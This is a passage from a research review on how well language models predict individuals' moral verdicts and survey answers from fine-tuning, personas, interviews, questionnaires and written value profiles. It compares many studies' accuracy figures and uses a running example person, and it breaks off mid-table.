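Training raised Llama's polar score by 20.4 points, to 9.8 points above the score from always predicting the majority answer. Those 9.8 points are the better estimate of what Llama gained from the person's statements. A method with no language model did almost as well by finding the people whose answers overlapped most with the person's and predicting their majority answer. But that method searched the answers of about 92,000 people, and its polar score fell to 70.4% when it searched a random 1,600.

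The model was tested on new people but trained on all 253 questions, so this split by person doesn't show how well it would predict answers to a question nobody in the training data had answered. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a study by Kim and Lee that used the General Social Survey. Their fine-tuned model filled in people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Ines's sweater case could be either kind of question, depending on whether other people in the training data had judged it.

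### Progress since 2024

Later work on the same survey has used different tests, so its scores can't be compared directly with the 74.7%. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used prompts rather than training. For each of 480 people in 12 countries, a language model summarised the person's answers in each area of the survey, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was then prompted with the combined profile. When Gemini had to predict the answers in a whole area that had been hidden, such as religion, it scored 57.4% with the profiles and 52.1% with IndieValueCatalog's statements. The profiles' advantage ranged from 13.7 points in Britain to 0.1 in Egypt.

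The profiles scored 90.8% when no area was hidden, but the model was then answering the same questions that the profile summarised. That figure therefore measures how much of the questionnaire's information the profile kept, and only the 57.4% measures how well the model predicts unseen answers.

Prompting without training remains weak on these surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple lookup based on demographics. None beat the lookup's 58.9% on individual answers to the General Social Survey. On the World Values Survey, when asked for a single answer, the models scored 14 to 22 points below the lookup.

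### Demographics or identity?

If a trained model improves when it receives facts about the person, it may have learned how those facts relate to judgments, or it may have learned to recognise particular people. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Its five datasets contain 147,297 ratings, none of them moral verdicts.

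The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with rank-8 adapters on four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater
- the text with both

They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points, and tested two splits.

When the texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. The rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, neither helped noticeably. An ID can't help with a rater who wasn't in the training data, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to rate texts.

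The researchers then divided the familiar raters by how common their demographic profile was. Demographics helped most with people whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test set, and gave no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had evidently been using rare combinations to identify individual raters. Similarly, if Ines were the only pharmacist in a study, the word "pharmacist" could improve predictions about her without the model having learned anything about pharmacists.

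The results also show that a shared model can learn a person's habits from a modest number of training ratings. In four of the five tasks, raters contributed only about 29 to 35 each on average. Some of the habits the ID captured may have been simple, such as calling everything slightly offensive. To use an ID for Ines, however, a researcher would have to retrain the model with her verdicts included. A shared model that takes verdicts as input avoids this retraining.

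### How trained predictors fail

A personal model may memorise its training cases. The usual sign is near-perfect accuracy on the verdicts it trained on and much lower accuracy on held-out ones, often with high confidence in the wrong answers. Another check is to change a detail that should matter. For example, Ines excused someone for missing a birthday dinner to drive an injured neighbour to hospital. If the neighbour had only wanted a lift to the cinema, she would probably call missing the dinner wrong, but a model that had memorised the wording might still predict "acceptable".

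A trained model's accuracy can also depend on the format of the questions and of the personal information it receives. An IndieValueReasoner trained only on polar answers scored 73.6% on polar questions but 44.1% on refined ones, less than always choosing the majority answer would score. One trained only on refined answers scored 59.9% on refined questions and 73.3% on polar ones. Training on the finer scale therefore transferred to the coarser one, but not the reverse. A version trained with demographic descriptions scored 63.8% when given value statements instead, about ten points below a version trained on statements. Anyone who wants to use a model trained on "wrong" and "acceptable" to predict ratings from one to five should therefore test it on those ratings first.

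Another possibility is that the model learns the population's typical judgments and little about the person. Its average accuracy can then be high while most of its errors fall on people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern using 15 algorithms, most of them not large language models, on 46 datasets of individual ratings. Prediction error was higher for people who disagreed more with other raters. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared width of the rating scale. People who gave more ratings were not significantly easier to predict.

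Some of those dissenters may have been careless or inconsistent. As with examples and principle texts, swapping in another participant's verdicts would show whether a trained model is using Ines's own. The choice of population also matters. When Jiang and colleagues trained separate models on people from each continent, the models usually did best or second best on their own continent. The Oceania model, whose data came entirely from New Zealand, did poorly on most of the others.

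Even an accurate trained model does not show why it predicted a verdict. Orlikowski and colleagues note that their models learned people's rating behaviour "without explicating factors that govern it". A researcher could ask the model to explain a prediction, but training rewarded only correct verdicts, so the explanation might have nothing to do with the prediction. Deng and colleagues looked for reasons by breaking each dilemma into concepts and fitting an additional model of each person to those concepts. One group of participants gave more weight to loyalty and another to responsibility. But those weights come from the additional models and may not describe how the original models reached their answers. If a fine-tuned model wrongly predicted that Ines excuses lies within the family, she would have no sentence to correct and could only supply more verdicts and wait for someone to retrain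 it.

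## Describing the person instead: demographics, questionnaires and interviews

Persona conditioning starts from a description of the person, whereas written principles, examples and fine-tuning all start from the person's verdicts. The description can be anything from a line of demographics to a transcript of several thousand words.

| Level of detail | What the prompt would contain for Ines |
|---|---|
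| Demographics | Her age, sex, occupation, home town and vote |
| Questionnaire | Her answers to standard questions about personality and values, or the scores computed from them |
| Interview | A transcript in which she talks about her childhood, her job and the people she has fallen out with |

The wording of the request also varies. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares prompts that state the user's country, tell the model to answer as a person from that country, or tell it to predict how such a person would answer. For Ines, these would be "The user is Ines, a pharmacist", "Answer as Ines" and "Predict what Ines would say". Only the third is a request for a forecast, and the first includes no instruction to adapt the answer to her.

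A persona can change a model's verdicts without making them more like the person's. If the words "votes for the centre-left" changed the prediction in the sweater case, a researcher would need Ines's own verdict to tell whether the change was an improvement.

### Whether a persona changes the verdicts

Personas change what models answer. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) prompted models to prioritise one moral concern and then asked them to donate money. Models prompted to prioritise avoiding harm gave 39% less than models prompted to prioritise loyalty.

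Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, used the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. They wrote seven pairs of contrasting personas, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person", and put 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For each persona they calculated nine preferences, which measure how much a feature such as youth or high social status raises the chance that the model saves a group. Each preference runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. The distance between two personas with preferences $a_i$ and $b_i$ is

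$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Among the human players, age and gender made the most difference, and conservatives and progressives gave similar answers. In the models, political personas had by far the most striking effect. The distance between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas was 0.48. The conservative persona tended to save people of higher status, while the progressive persona reversed the preference that GPT-4o showed without a persona. No human group in the comparison reversed any of the nine preferences.

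Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the effect across 15 models and 100 personas. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 items ask people to rate general moral considerations and statements from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times in each role. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average rating for persona $p$ on question $q$, and $\bar\mu_q$ is the average for that question over all personas, a model's moral susceptibility is

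$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p=1}^{100}\left(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q\right)^2}$$

Susceptibility is the typical spread between personas, in points on the rating scale, and it ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04. When a model answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, the spread was only about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the least consistent models, so chance variation can't explain the effect of the personas. But the study had no human answers to compare with the models', so high susceptibility could mean that a model picks up real differences between people or that it exaggerates them.

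### Whether they move towards real people's

Kim and colleagues did compare their personas with the matching groups of players. Without a persona, GPT-4o's preferences were 0.852 away from those of players as a whole. With a persona, its distance from the matching group was smaller than that in six cases and larger in eight. The progressive persona was furthest from its group, at 1.160. GPT-3.5 was further away than GPT-4o without a persona, and 13 of the 14 personas brought it closer. Much stronger models have since replaced all three models tested. Group averages also can't show whether a persona would help to predict any one player's judgments.

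Other group comparisons are just as mixed. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), personas for Britain and South Africa tended to move models' answers away from human response rates, and personas for Brazil made almost no difference. The models matched people better on questions about what is normally acceptable than on questions about personal choice. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested 31 questions from the World Values Survey and found that demographic details caused large changes on a few questions but no general improvement.

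Part of the problem is that demographics contain little information about individual judgments. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Hu and Collier finding that demographics usually explain less than 10% of the variation in how people label texts. A linear prediction that explains 10% correlates with the labels at only about 0.32. A better language model can't recover information that Ines's age and vote don't contain.

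### Twins built from 500 answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether much more personal data would help. Its 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers ran 19 new studies with them, measuring 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share news articles. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and predicted the new ones.

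For a person's answer $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, the accuracy score was

$$1 - \frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is one point off scores 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers, then averaged the correlations.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
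|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks, because random answers scored 0.629. The full data added 0.014 to the score with no personal information, and its 0.002 advantage over demographics was not statistically significant. The improvement in correlation was clearer, though 0.197 is still weak. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

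On a rating scale, too, correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

The language model was only part of what limited the twins' accuracy. The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning program on other participants' answers to the same new question, answers the twins weren't given. Even with 650 of those participants and the full personal data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't beat the best version of GPT-4.1, which reached 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full data worked roughly as well as the full data.

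Few of the outcomes were verdicts on moral cases. But correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable. That is discouraging for predicting moral judgments, because someone asked about a lie to a grandmother, for example, may well know which answer sounds better.

### Two-hour interviews

Interviews produced more encouraging results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and followed up on their answers. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later.

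The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy is the share of 150 survey questions on which the model picked the person's exact answer. The last column divides each average by the participants' retest agreement.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
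| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

An earlier version reported normalised accuracies of 0.83 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics, as quoted in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). In the current data, a program that gave everyone the most common answer would score 0.75, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that a few demographic facts go three-quarters of the way to reproducing a person.

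The interviews' nine-point advantage over demographics doesn't depend on normalisation, and much of it remained when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, which left accuracy at 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, so the facts in the interviews seem to matter much more than the way people expressed them. This is encouraging for methods that describe a person in a short text, although an interview summary can include facts about someone's life that no list of moral principles would contain.

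### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. If Ines answers 2 on a seven-point scale and the model predicts 4, the prediction scores 0.667 on Peng and colleagues' measure and zero on Park and colleagues'. Random answers score 0.629 on the first and 35% on the second, before any normalisation. Neither 0.748 nor 0.83 is the share of a person's answers that a twin gets right.

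The studies also calculated correlations differently. For personality traits and economic games, Park and colleagues mainly report a correlation across questions within each person. A model can score well on this by predicting that people give larger amounts in one game than in another. In the games, the simulations with demographics reached 0.56, and those with interviews and survey answers reached 0.45. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across people for each game, as Peng and colleagues had done, the averages fell to 0.04 and 0.11. The participants' own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.44.

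But scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. On survey questions with ordered answers, the simulations based on both interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.64 across people. This figure estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes rather than recorded answers, which usually makes it somewhat higher, but the gap from 0.197 is too large to dismiss.

The most likely explanation is how closely the material the model read was related to what it had to predict. Even after Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The 19 new studies asked people to respond to unfamiliar material, such as particular articles and job advertisements, and the earlier questionnaires contained much less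 information relevant to it.

Kinzinger and Hartmann give this explanation some support. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, predicted 183 other answers from the survey, and scored the predictions in essentially the same way as Peng and colleagues. The best correlation (0.590) and the best accuracy (78.8%) came from different models. More personal data helped, with diminishing returns. When the model had all the data, the original questions and answers gave better accuracy than a narrative summary.

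The relevance of information about a person can matter more than its quantity. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires. Using only the most relevant information about each person worked nearly as well as using everything available, while demographics alone did much worse. On a set of decision-making tasks, however, most correlations across people were below 0.30. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz and colleagues (2026) likewise found that personal descriptions had only a minor effect on predictions of how individuals behaved in psychology experiments.

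An interview in which Ines described how a relative's kind lies had hurt her could be very useful for predicting her verdict in the sweater case, while two hours about her job and neighbourhood might add little to her demographics. None of these studies tested this, because none measured how well interviews predict individual verdicts on a set of moral cases.

### What a values questionnaire leaves open

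A questionnaire about values seems closer to moral judgment than questions about work or personality. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a representative sample of 959 Americans complete their 57-item questionnaire, then chose 152 widely differing profiles. They generated advice for these people on dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma, the method multiplies a value's importance to the person, $u_v$, by its relevance to the case, $r_v$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1:

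$$s_v = u_v\, r_v$$

The two values with the highest products go into the prompt. An AI rater then scores how strongly the reply expresses each relevant value, and the researchers compare the resulting ranking with the person's own.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Demographics | 0.133 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 |
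| The two selected values | 0.372 |
| The two selected values, with trained adapters | 0.522 |

Demographics were almost useless here, and selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all 19. But the evaluation judged each reply against the same profile that had guided it, not against held-out verdicts, so the scores measure only how well the model followed a description of someone's values.

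The formula also shows why a questionnaire may not settle a case. The number $s_v$ depends on how much a value matters to Ines and whether it is at stake, but not on which verdict it supports. If she scores high on caring for the people close to her, that value could favour the lie in the sweater case, because it spares her grandmother's feelings, or the truth, because her grandmother deserves honesty, so two people with the same score could give opposite verdicts.

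The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a similar gap. It scores care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity but has no separate score for honesty, and Ines's most distinctive view is that lying is worse than keeping quiet. A researcher could add a question about this, but would have to know in advance that it mattered.

A model could misapply even a suitable score. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' concrete judgments don't always fit the abstract principles they endorse. A model playing Ines might fill in a questionnaire much as she would and still judge cases differently from her. The changes that Costa and colleagues found in questionnaire answers may therefore not carry over to verdicts.

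### How stereotyping shows in the errors

When a description doesn't settle a case, the model often uses what it associates with people of that type. Peng and colleagues looked for this by comparing sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The full twins, which had more than 500 answers from each person, were closest to the demographic twins, which had 14 demographic facts. Their answers differed by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.175 between the full twins and a model with no personal information, and 0.252 between the full twins and the real people.

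Park and colleagues repeated the test with their own participants. Simulations based on people's short paragraphs about themselves matched the demographic prediction on 75% of questions and the person's actual answer on 60%. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the demographic prediction on 69% and the person's actual answer on 73%. When these simulations departed from the demographic prediction, they gave the person's answer 64% of the time. Detailed and relevant information can evidently overcome much of the stereotyping, at least with a recent model and familiar survey topics.

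Stereotyping also makes people's opinions look more closely tied to their politics than they are. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average strength of the correlation between a survey attitude and political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. The political personas in the Moral Machine study show the same exaggeration in moral choices.

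The stereotype can also be wrong about the group. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries and compared the estimates with a survey of 93,198 people. The models systematically overestimated concern for care and underestimated concern for purity. A persona that gave only someone's nationality could carry that error into every prediction about people from that country.

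Lower accuracy for a group doesn't prove stereotyping, because some groups are harder to predict for other reasons. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern for education and income, but the groups with the least accurate predictions were also those whose own answers changed most over two weeks.

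A better sign is that the wrong predictions tend to match the group's usual answer. Suppose the model expects centre-left voters to forgive white lies. It would predict "acceptable" for Ines in the sweater case and make the same mistake for every other strict centre-left voter in the study, while doing well on the lenient ones. To detect this, a researcher could pair Ines with someone of the same age, job and politics who excuses the lie. A demographic persona gives both the same prediction, so it must be wrong about one.

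## Comparisons on the same people and the same data

The scores reported for the four methods mostly come from different people answering different questions, so we can't use them to rank the methods. A fairer comparison gives one model different kinds of information about the same people and scores it on the same held-out answers. In their value profiles study, Sorensen and colleagues did this with a person's example ratings, a text written from those ratings, and the person's demographics.

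### How the value profiles study worked

A value profile is a kind of principle text. Through the encoder prompt, a model received some of a rater's ratings and instructions to list, in bullet points, values or beliefs the rater might hold that were general enough to apply to other situations. The instructions included the line "it is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". From Ines's ten verdicts, a model might list honesty, promise-keeping and respect for privacy, along with guesses that the cases barely support, such as a religious upbringing.

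The researchers tried Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller open models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, as encoders. They didn't train any of them, partly to keep the profiles understandable to people. Training an encoder purely for accuracy could have rewarded phrases that helped the decoder but made no sense to people.

The decoder was a version of Gemma 2 9B without chatbot training. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each kind of information, so every copy was tested on the format it was trained on. They repeated the training and testing with five random splits of the raters.

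Four of the six datasets had more than 30,000 ratings each. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to 77 opinion questions. In the hate speech dataset, 864 people judged online comments, and in DICES, 160 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. ValuePrism contains judgments of whether an act is moral, immoral or dependent on context. The other two datasets, on British political opinions and chatbot preferences, had fewer than 10,000 ratings each.

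### Examples, profiles and demographics

The table shows held-out accuracy with profiles written by Gemini and with the largest set of examples tested, which was up to 16 ratings for DICES and up to 32 for the others.

| Dataset | Demographics | Written profile | Examples | Usable information kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
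| DICES | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | – | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

Examples gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, but profiles were never more than two points behind. The last column compares the two using log loss. If $T$ is the text and $E$ the examples, the share kept is

$$\frac{I(T \to Y \mid X)}{I(E \to Y \mid X)}$$

On OpinionQA, for instance, the examples reduced the loss by 0.23 bits per answer and the profile reduced it by 0.17, or 74% as much.

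Demographics helped substantially only on OpinionQA, where many questions are political. A rater's political ideology alone supplied about 70% of the usable information that all 11 demographic facts supplied together. When the decoder received both the demographics and the profile, its loss was the same as with 32 examples, so each description supplied some information the other lacked. On hate speech and DICES, adding demographics to the profile made no real difference.

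Wang and colleagues also found that removing demographics from their written profiles of World Values Survey respondents lowered accuracy only slightly, from 90.8% to 90.5%, though these profiles already summarised the answers being predicted.

### How many examples is a profile worth?

Another way to measure a profile is to find the number of examples that gives the same loss. These are the losses in bits, where lower is better:

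| Dataset | Profile | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Hate speech | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DICES | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – |
| ValuePrism | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

A profile predicted about as well as 8 examples on OpinionQA, 16 on ValuePrism, and between 4 and 8 on the other two. If moral verdicts were like hate speech ratings in this respect, a researcher with only Ines's ten verdicts would do slightly better by putting them directly into the prompt.

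This comparison somewhat favors the profiles, because the encoder read all the ratings set aside for describing a rater, while the decoder received at most 16 or 32 of them as examples. The difference was largest on DICES, where raters gave about 400 ratings each and the encoder read roughly 200 on average. Its profile still predicted less well than 8 examples. The 71% for DICES therefore doesn't measure the share of information the encoder's summary kept, which could be much lower. The encoder's advantage was smaller on hate speech and ValuePrism, where raters averaged fewer than 50 ratings.

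The same calculation gives the absurd result that profiles "preserved" 220% of the information in the examples for PRISM, the chatbot preference dataset. Most people in PRISM had contributed only five or six ratings. The examples reduced the loss by about 0.013 bits and the profiles by about 0.029, and the margin of error on each loss was about 0.01 bits. The ratio of two numbers this close to zero can be almost any percentage. The smaller Gemma encoders scored 145% and 191% on the same data, and sorting the raters into eight groups scored 5%. Sorensen and colleagues put little weight on the two small datasets.

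### A bad profile can be worse than none

The results above depend on Gemini as the encoder. The next table shows the share of usable information that each encoder's profiles kept. The last row uses a different method, which gives each rater one of eight ready-made profiles.

| Source of the profile | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 18% | −14% | 72% |
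| Gemma 2 27B | 76% | 33% | −36% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |
| Best-fitting of eight profiles | 77% | 46% | 93% | 23% |

On hate speech, the smaller encoders lost most of the benefit. On DICES, predictions were worse with their profiles than with no information about the rater. DICES supplied only about 80 raters for training, so the decoder may have learned links between phrases and ratings that held only for those people, instead of learning to ignore unreliable profiles.

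The small encoders did reasonably well on ValuePrism, perhaps because that task is mostly naming a value. Toxicity raters differ partly in how readily they call something toxic. To describe that, an encoder has to judge whether someone's ratings are unusually harsh for the conversations they saw, which is harder than noticing that they care about fairness. An encoder for Ines would need both skills. Much better models have since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a current encoder would probably keep more of the information, though this study can't show how much more.

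To create the ready-made profiles, the researchers took 100 profiles written for various raters and had the decoder predict every rating under each one. An algorithm then looked for the eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each rater was matched to the best-fitting one. A new rater received the profile that best predicted the ratings set aside to describe that rater.

Matching each person to an existing profile that fit their ratings worked better than writing them an individual profile on DICES, and slightly better on OpinionQA. A profile written for someone else can predict a person's ratings better than one written for that person but never checked against them. Inverse Constitutional AI relies on the same kind of check when it tests candidate rules against past choices. On hate speech and ValuePrism, though, eight profiles were too few to cover the variety of raters. If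 people's moral disagreements came down to a few common outlooks, a researcher could find the one closest to Ines's, but the ValuePrism results can't show whether they do.

### Can a reader see why the prediction changed?

A fine-tuned decoder's predictions might depend on a profile in ways that have little to do with its meaning. To check for this, Sorensen and colleagues computed the decoder's predictions for each case under 100 profiles and picked the two profiles whose predictions differed most. They then showed a reader the case, the two profiles and the two sets of predicted probabilities, and asked which set belonged to which profile.

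One case was about choosing not to get a vaccine. The decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% under a profile that expressed a strong belief in personal liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% under one that put the collective good ahead of individual needs. Most people could match each profile to its judgment without seeing any ratings.

The reader was right 91.7% of the time on ValuePrism, 94.8–96.3% on the other three large datasets, and 80% on PRISM. Guessing would score 50%. So the decoder was responding to the ordinary meaning of the profiles, and Ines could reasonably expect that editing a sentence about lying would change predictions about lies. However, the reader was Gemini rather than a person, and it saw only the pairs with the largest differences. The test also can't show whether a profile describes its rater correctly. If an encoder wrongly wrote that Ines excuses lies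 within the family, the decoder would predict "acceptable" for the sweater case, and a reader would find that prediction understandable given the profile.

### Raters who aren't people

ValuePrism is the study's only dataset of moral judgments, but its "raters" are written values, rights and duties rather than people. For example, one "rater" might be individual liberty, and its "ratings" would be judgments of various acts from the standpoint of liberty.

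A rater like this is unusually easy to describe in writing because it is itself a written value. For liberty, for example, the encoder receives judgments of a few dozen acts and must infer the value behind them. When the researchers gave the decoder the original value instead of a profile, accuracy was 80.1%, less than three percentage points higher than with the profile Gemini wrote.

Ines holds several values that sometimes conflict. Her principle text has to cover lying, silence, promises, emergencies and friendship, and it still doesn't make clear what she will say about the surprise party. A profile of one value contains no such conflicts, so the 94% is probably too optimistic for people's moral verdicts. The 71–76% from the other large datasets comes from real people, but it is for their opinions and ratings of offensive language rather than their moral verdicts.

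The study also leaves out one of the four methods, a model trained further on each person's own ratings. All its decoders were fine-tuned on many raters, so it compares three kinds of information inside one shared fine-tuned model.

### Why a summary can't add information but can still help

A text computed from someone's examples can't tell an ideal predictor anything that the examples don't. Suppose a predictor does well with Ines's principle text. Another predictor could take her ten verdicts, write the same text from them, and then make the same prediction. The best predictor with access to the verdicts must therefore do at least as well as the best predictor with the text. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

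$$I(Y; T \mid X) \le I(Y; E \mid X)$$

Here $I$ is ordinary mutual information, which assumes the best possible predictor. The rule still holds with a better encoder, because that predictor could use the same encoder.

Summaries usually lose information. In the earlier calculation about white lies, the probability that Ines would condemn the sweater lie was 60% after she had condemned one white lie and 82.5% after two. Suppose the encoder writes "She objects to white lies" in both situations. A decoder given only this sentence can't distinguish them. If the two situations are equally common, its best single prediction is about 71%, which raises its average log loss by 0.045 bits per verdict. The encoder could avoid this loss by stating how many lies she had judged, but any short text has to leave something out.

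The inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because usable information depends on what a particular family of models can do with its input. To predict from Ines's raw verdicts, a decoder has to detect that she condemned the lies about the haircut and the bland meal but accepted silence about the singing and the divorce. If an encoder has already written "lying is wrong, but keeping quiet is fine", the decoder only has to apply that sentence. A small decoder might be able to apply the sentence but not detect the pattern in the verdicts. It would then predict better from the sentence, even though the sentence contains less information.

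In principle, then, a profile could keep more than 100% of the usable information in the examples. On the four large datasets, no individually written profile did. On ValuePrism, the original value beat 32 examples, 80.1% to 77.9%, but nobody had computed it from the examples, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. The inequality also doesn't apply if Ines edits her principles. When she adds that a promise lapses once the other person no longer cares about it, she supplies information that her ten verdicts may not contain.

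### Why examples helped here

Examples were the best source of information in Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles study, but they barely helped the chatbots that Dickerson and colleagues tested on kidney choices. This is probably because Sorensen and colleagues had trained their decoder to use examples. The decoder could learn from other raters' data how much one rating implies about the next.

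*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* tests this explanation more directly, though not on moral data. The researchers trained a system to predict individual annotators' labels in two stages, first on examples from many datasets and then on other ratings from the same dataset. They also ran the system without training, and with training but only one example. The table shows the share of wrong predictions for irony and a measure of average distance from the person's rating for sarcasm, and lower is better for both.

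| Predictor | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 31.6% | 0.239 |
| Examples, no training | 33.6% | 0.192 |
| One example, with training | 30.5% | 0.185 |
| Full set of examples, with training | 28.9% | 0.156 |

On irony, the untrained model did worse than always guessing the most frequent label, even with about 16 of the annotator's own ratings in the prompt. After training, it beat that baseline, but only part of the improvement came from the annotator's examples. Using the full set instead of one example lowered the error by 1.6 points.

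Untrained models can sometimes use examples well. On sarcasm, the untrained model easily beat always guessing the most frequent label. On two smaller datasets with four annotators each, training made no significant difference. A larger model helped, but an untrained model with 27 billion parameters still did worse on irony and sarcasm than a trained one with 12 billion.

Training on varied examples may mostly improve the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not its accuracy. *Spectrum Tuning* trained models on sets of examples from more than 40 sources and tested them on separate sources. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, this training lowered the log loss from 1.50 to 1.36, but accuracy rose only from 42.1% to 42.6%. Across 15 such comparisons with raw language models, log loss improved in 14, while accuracy improved in three and got worse in two.

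The training explanation remains untested on kidney choices because Dickerson and colleagues apparently gave their fine-tuned models no information about the individual. The obvious next step is to train a model on many respondents, with 20 of each respondent's choices in the prompt, and test it on new respondents.

### Shorter texts against full histories

Three papers from 2026 compare short descriptions with raw personal data in other areas. All three include models that weren't trained on that data, and with those models the short descriptions usually worked better.

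Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether people would buy particular products at particular prices. The participants came from the same survey project as Peng and colleagues' digital twins and had already answered about 500 questions. The researchers wanted to replace the long transcript of those answers with a few relevant facts and a written rule for using them.

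Their system worked in three steps:

1. A language model read 20 purchase questions, without the answers, and proposed six traits that might matter.
2. For each trait, the system collected the relevant answers from a person's transcript and tested whether they improved predictions.
3. It wrote and compared rules for when each trait should affect a prediction, and in which direction.

The test in step 2 used 20 people and 20 products, or 400 decisions. For a trait $c$, it measured

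$$\Delta_c = \text{accuracy with the evidence for } c - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The two traits that passed were restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands. Together they were based on only seven of a person's earlier answers. One participant, for example, avoided mainstream brands and said no when asked about a supermarket's own-brand chicken wings. The model had predicted yes from the full transcript and no from the short persona.

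The researchers then tested the system on 30 new people and 20 new products, a split by both person and case. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice, so each method has two scores.

| Model and input | First set of answers | Second set of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, full transcript | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, short persona and rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, full transcript | 60.5% | 60.8% |
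| GPT-5.4 nano, traits that had failed the test | 57.1% | 55.8% |

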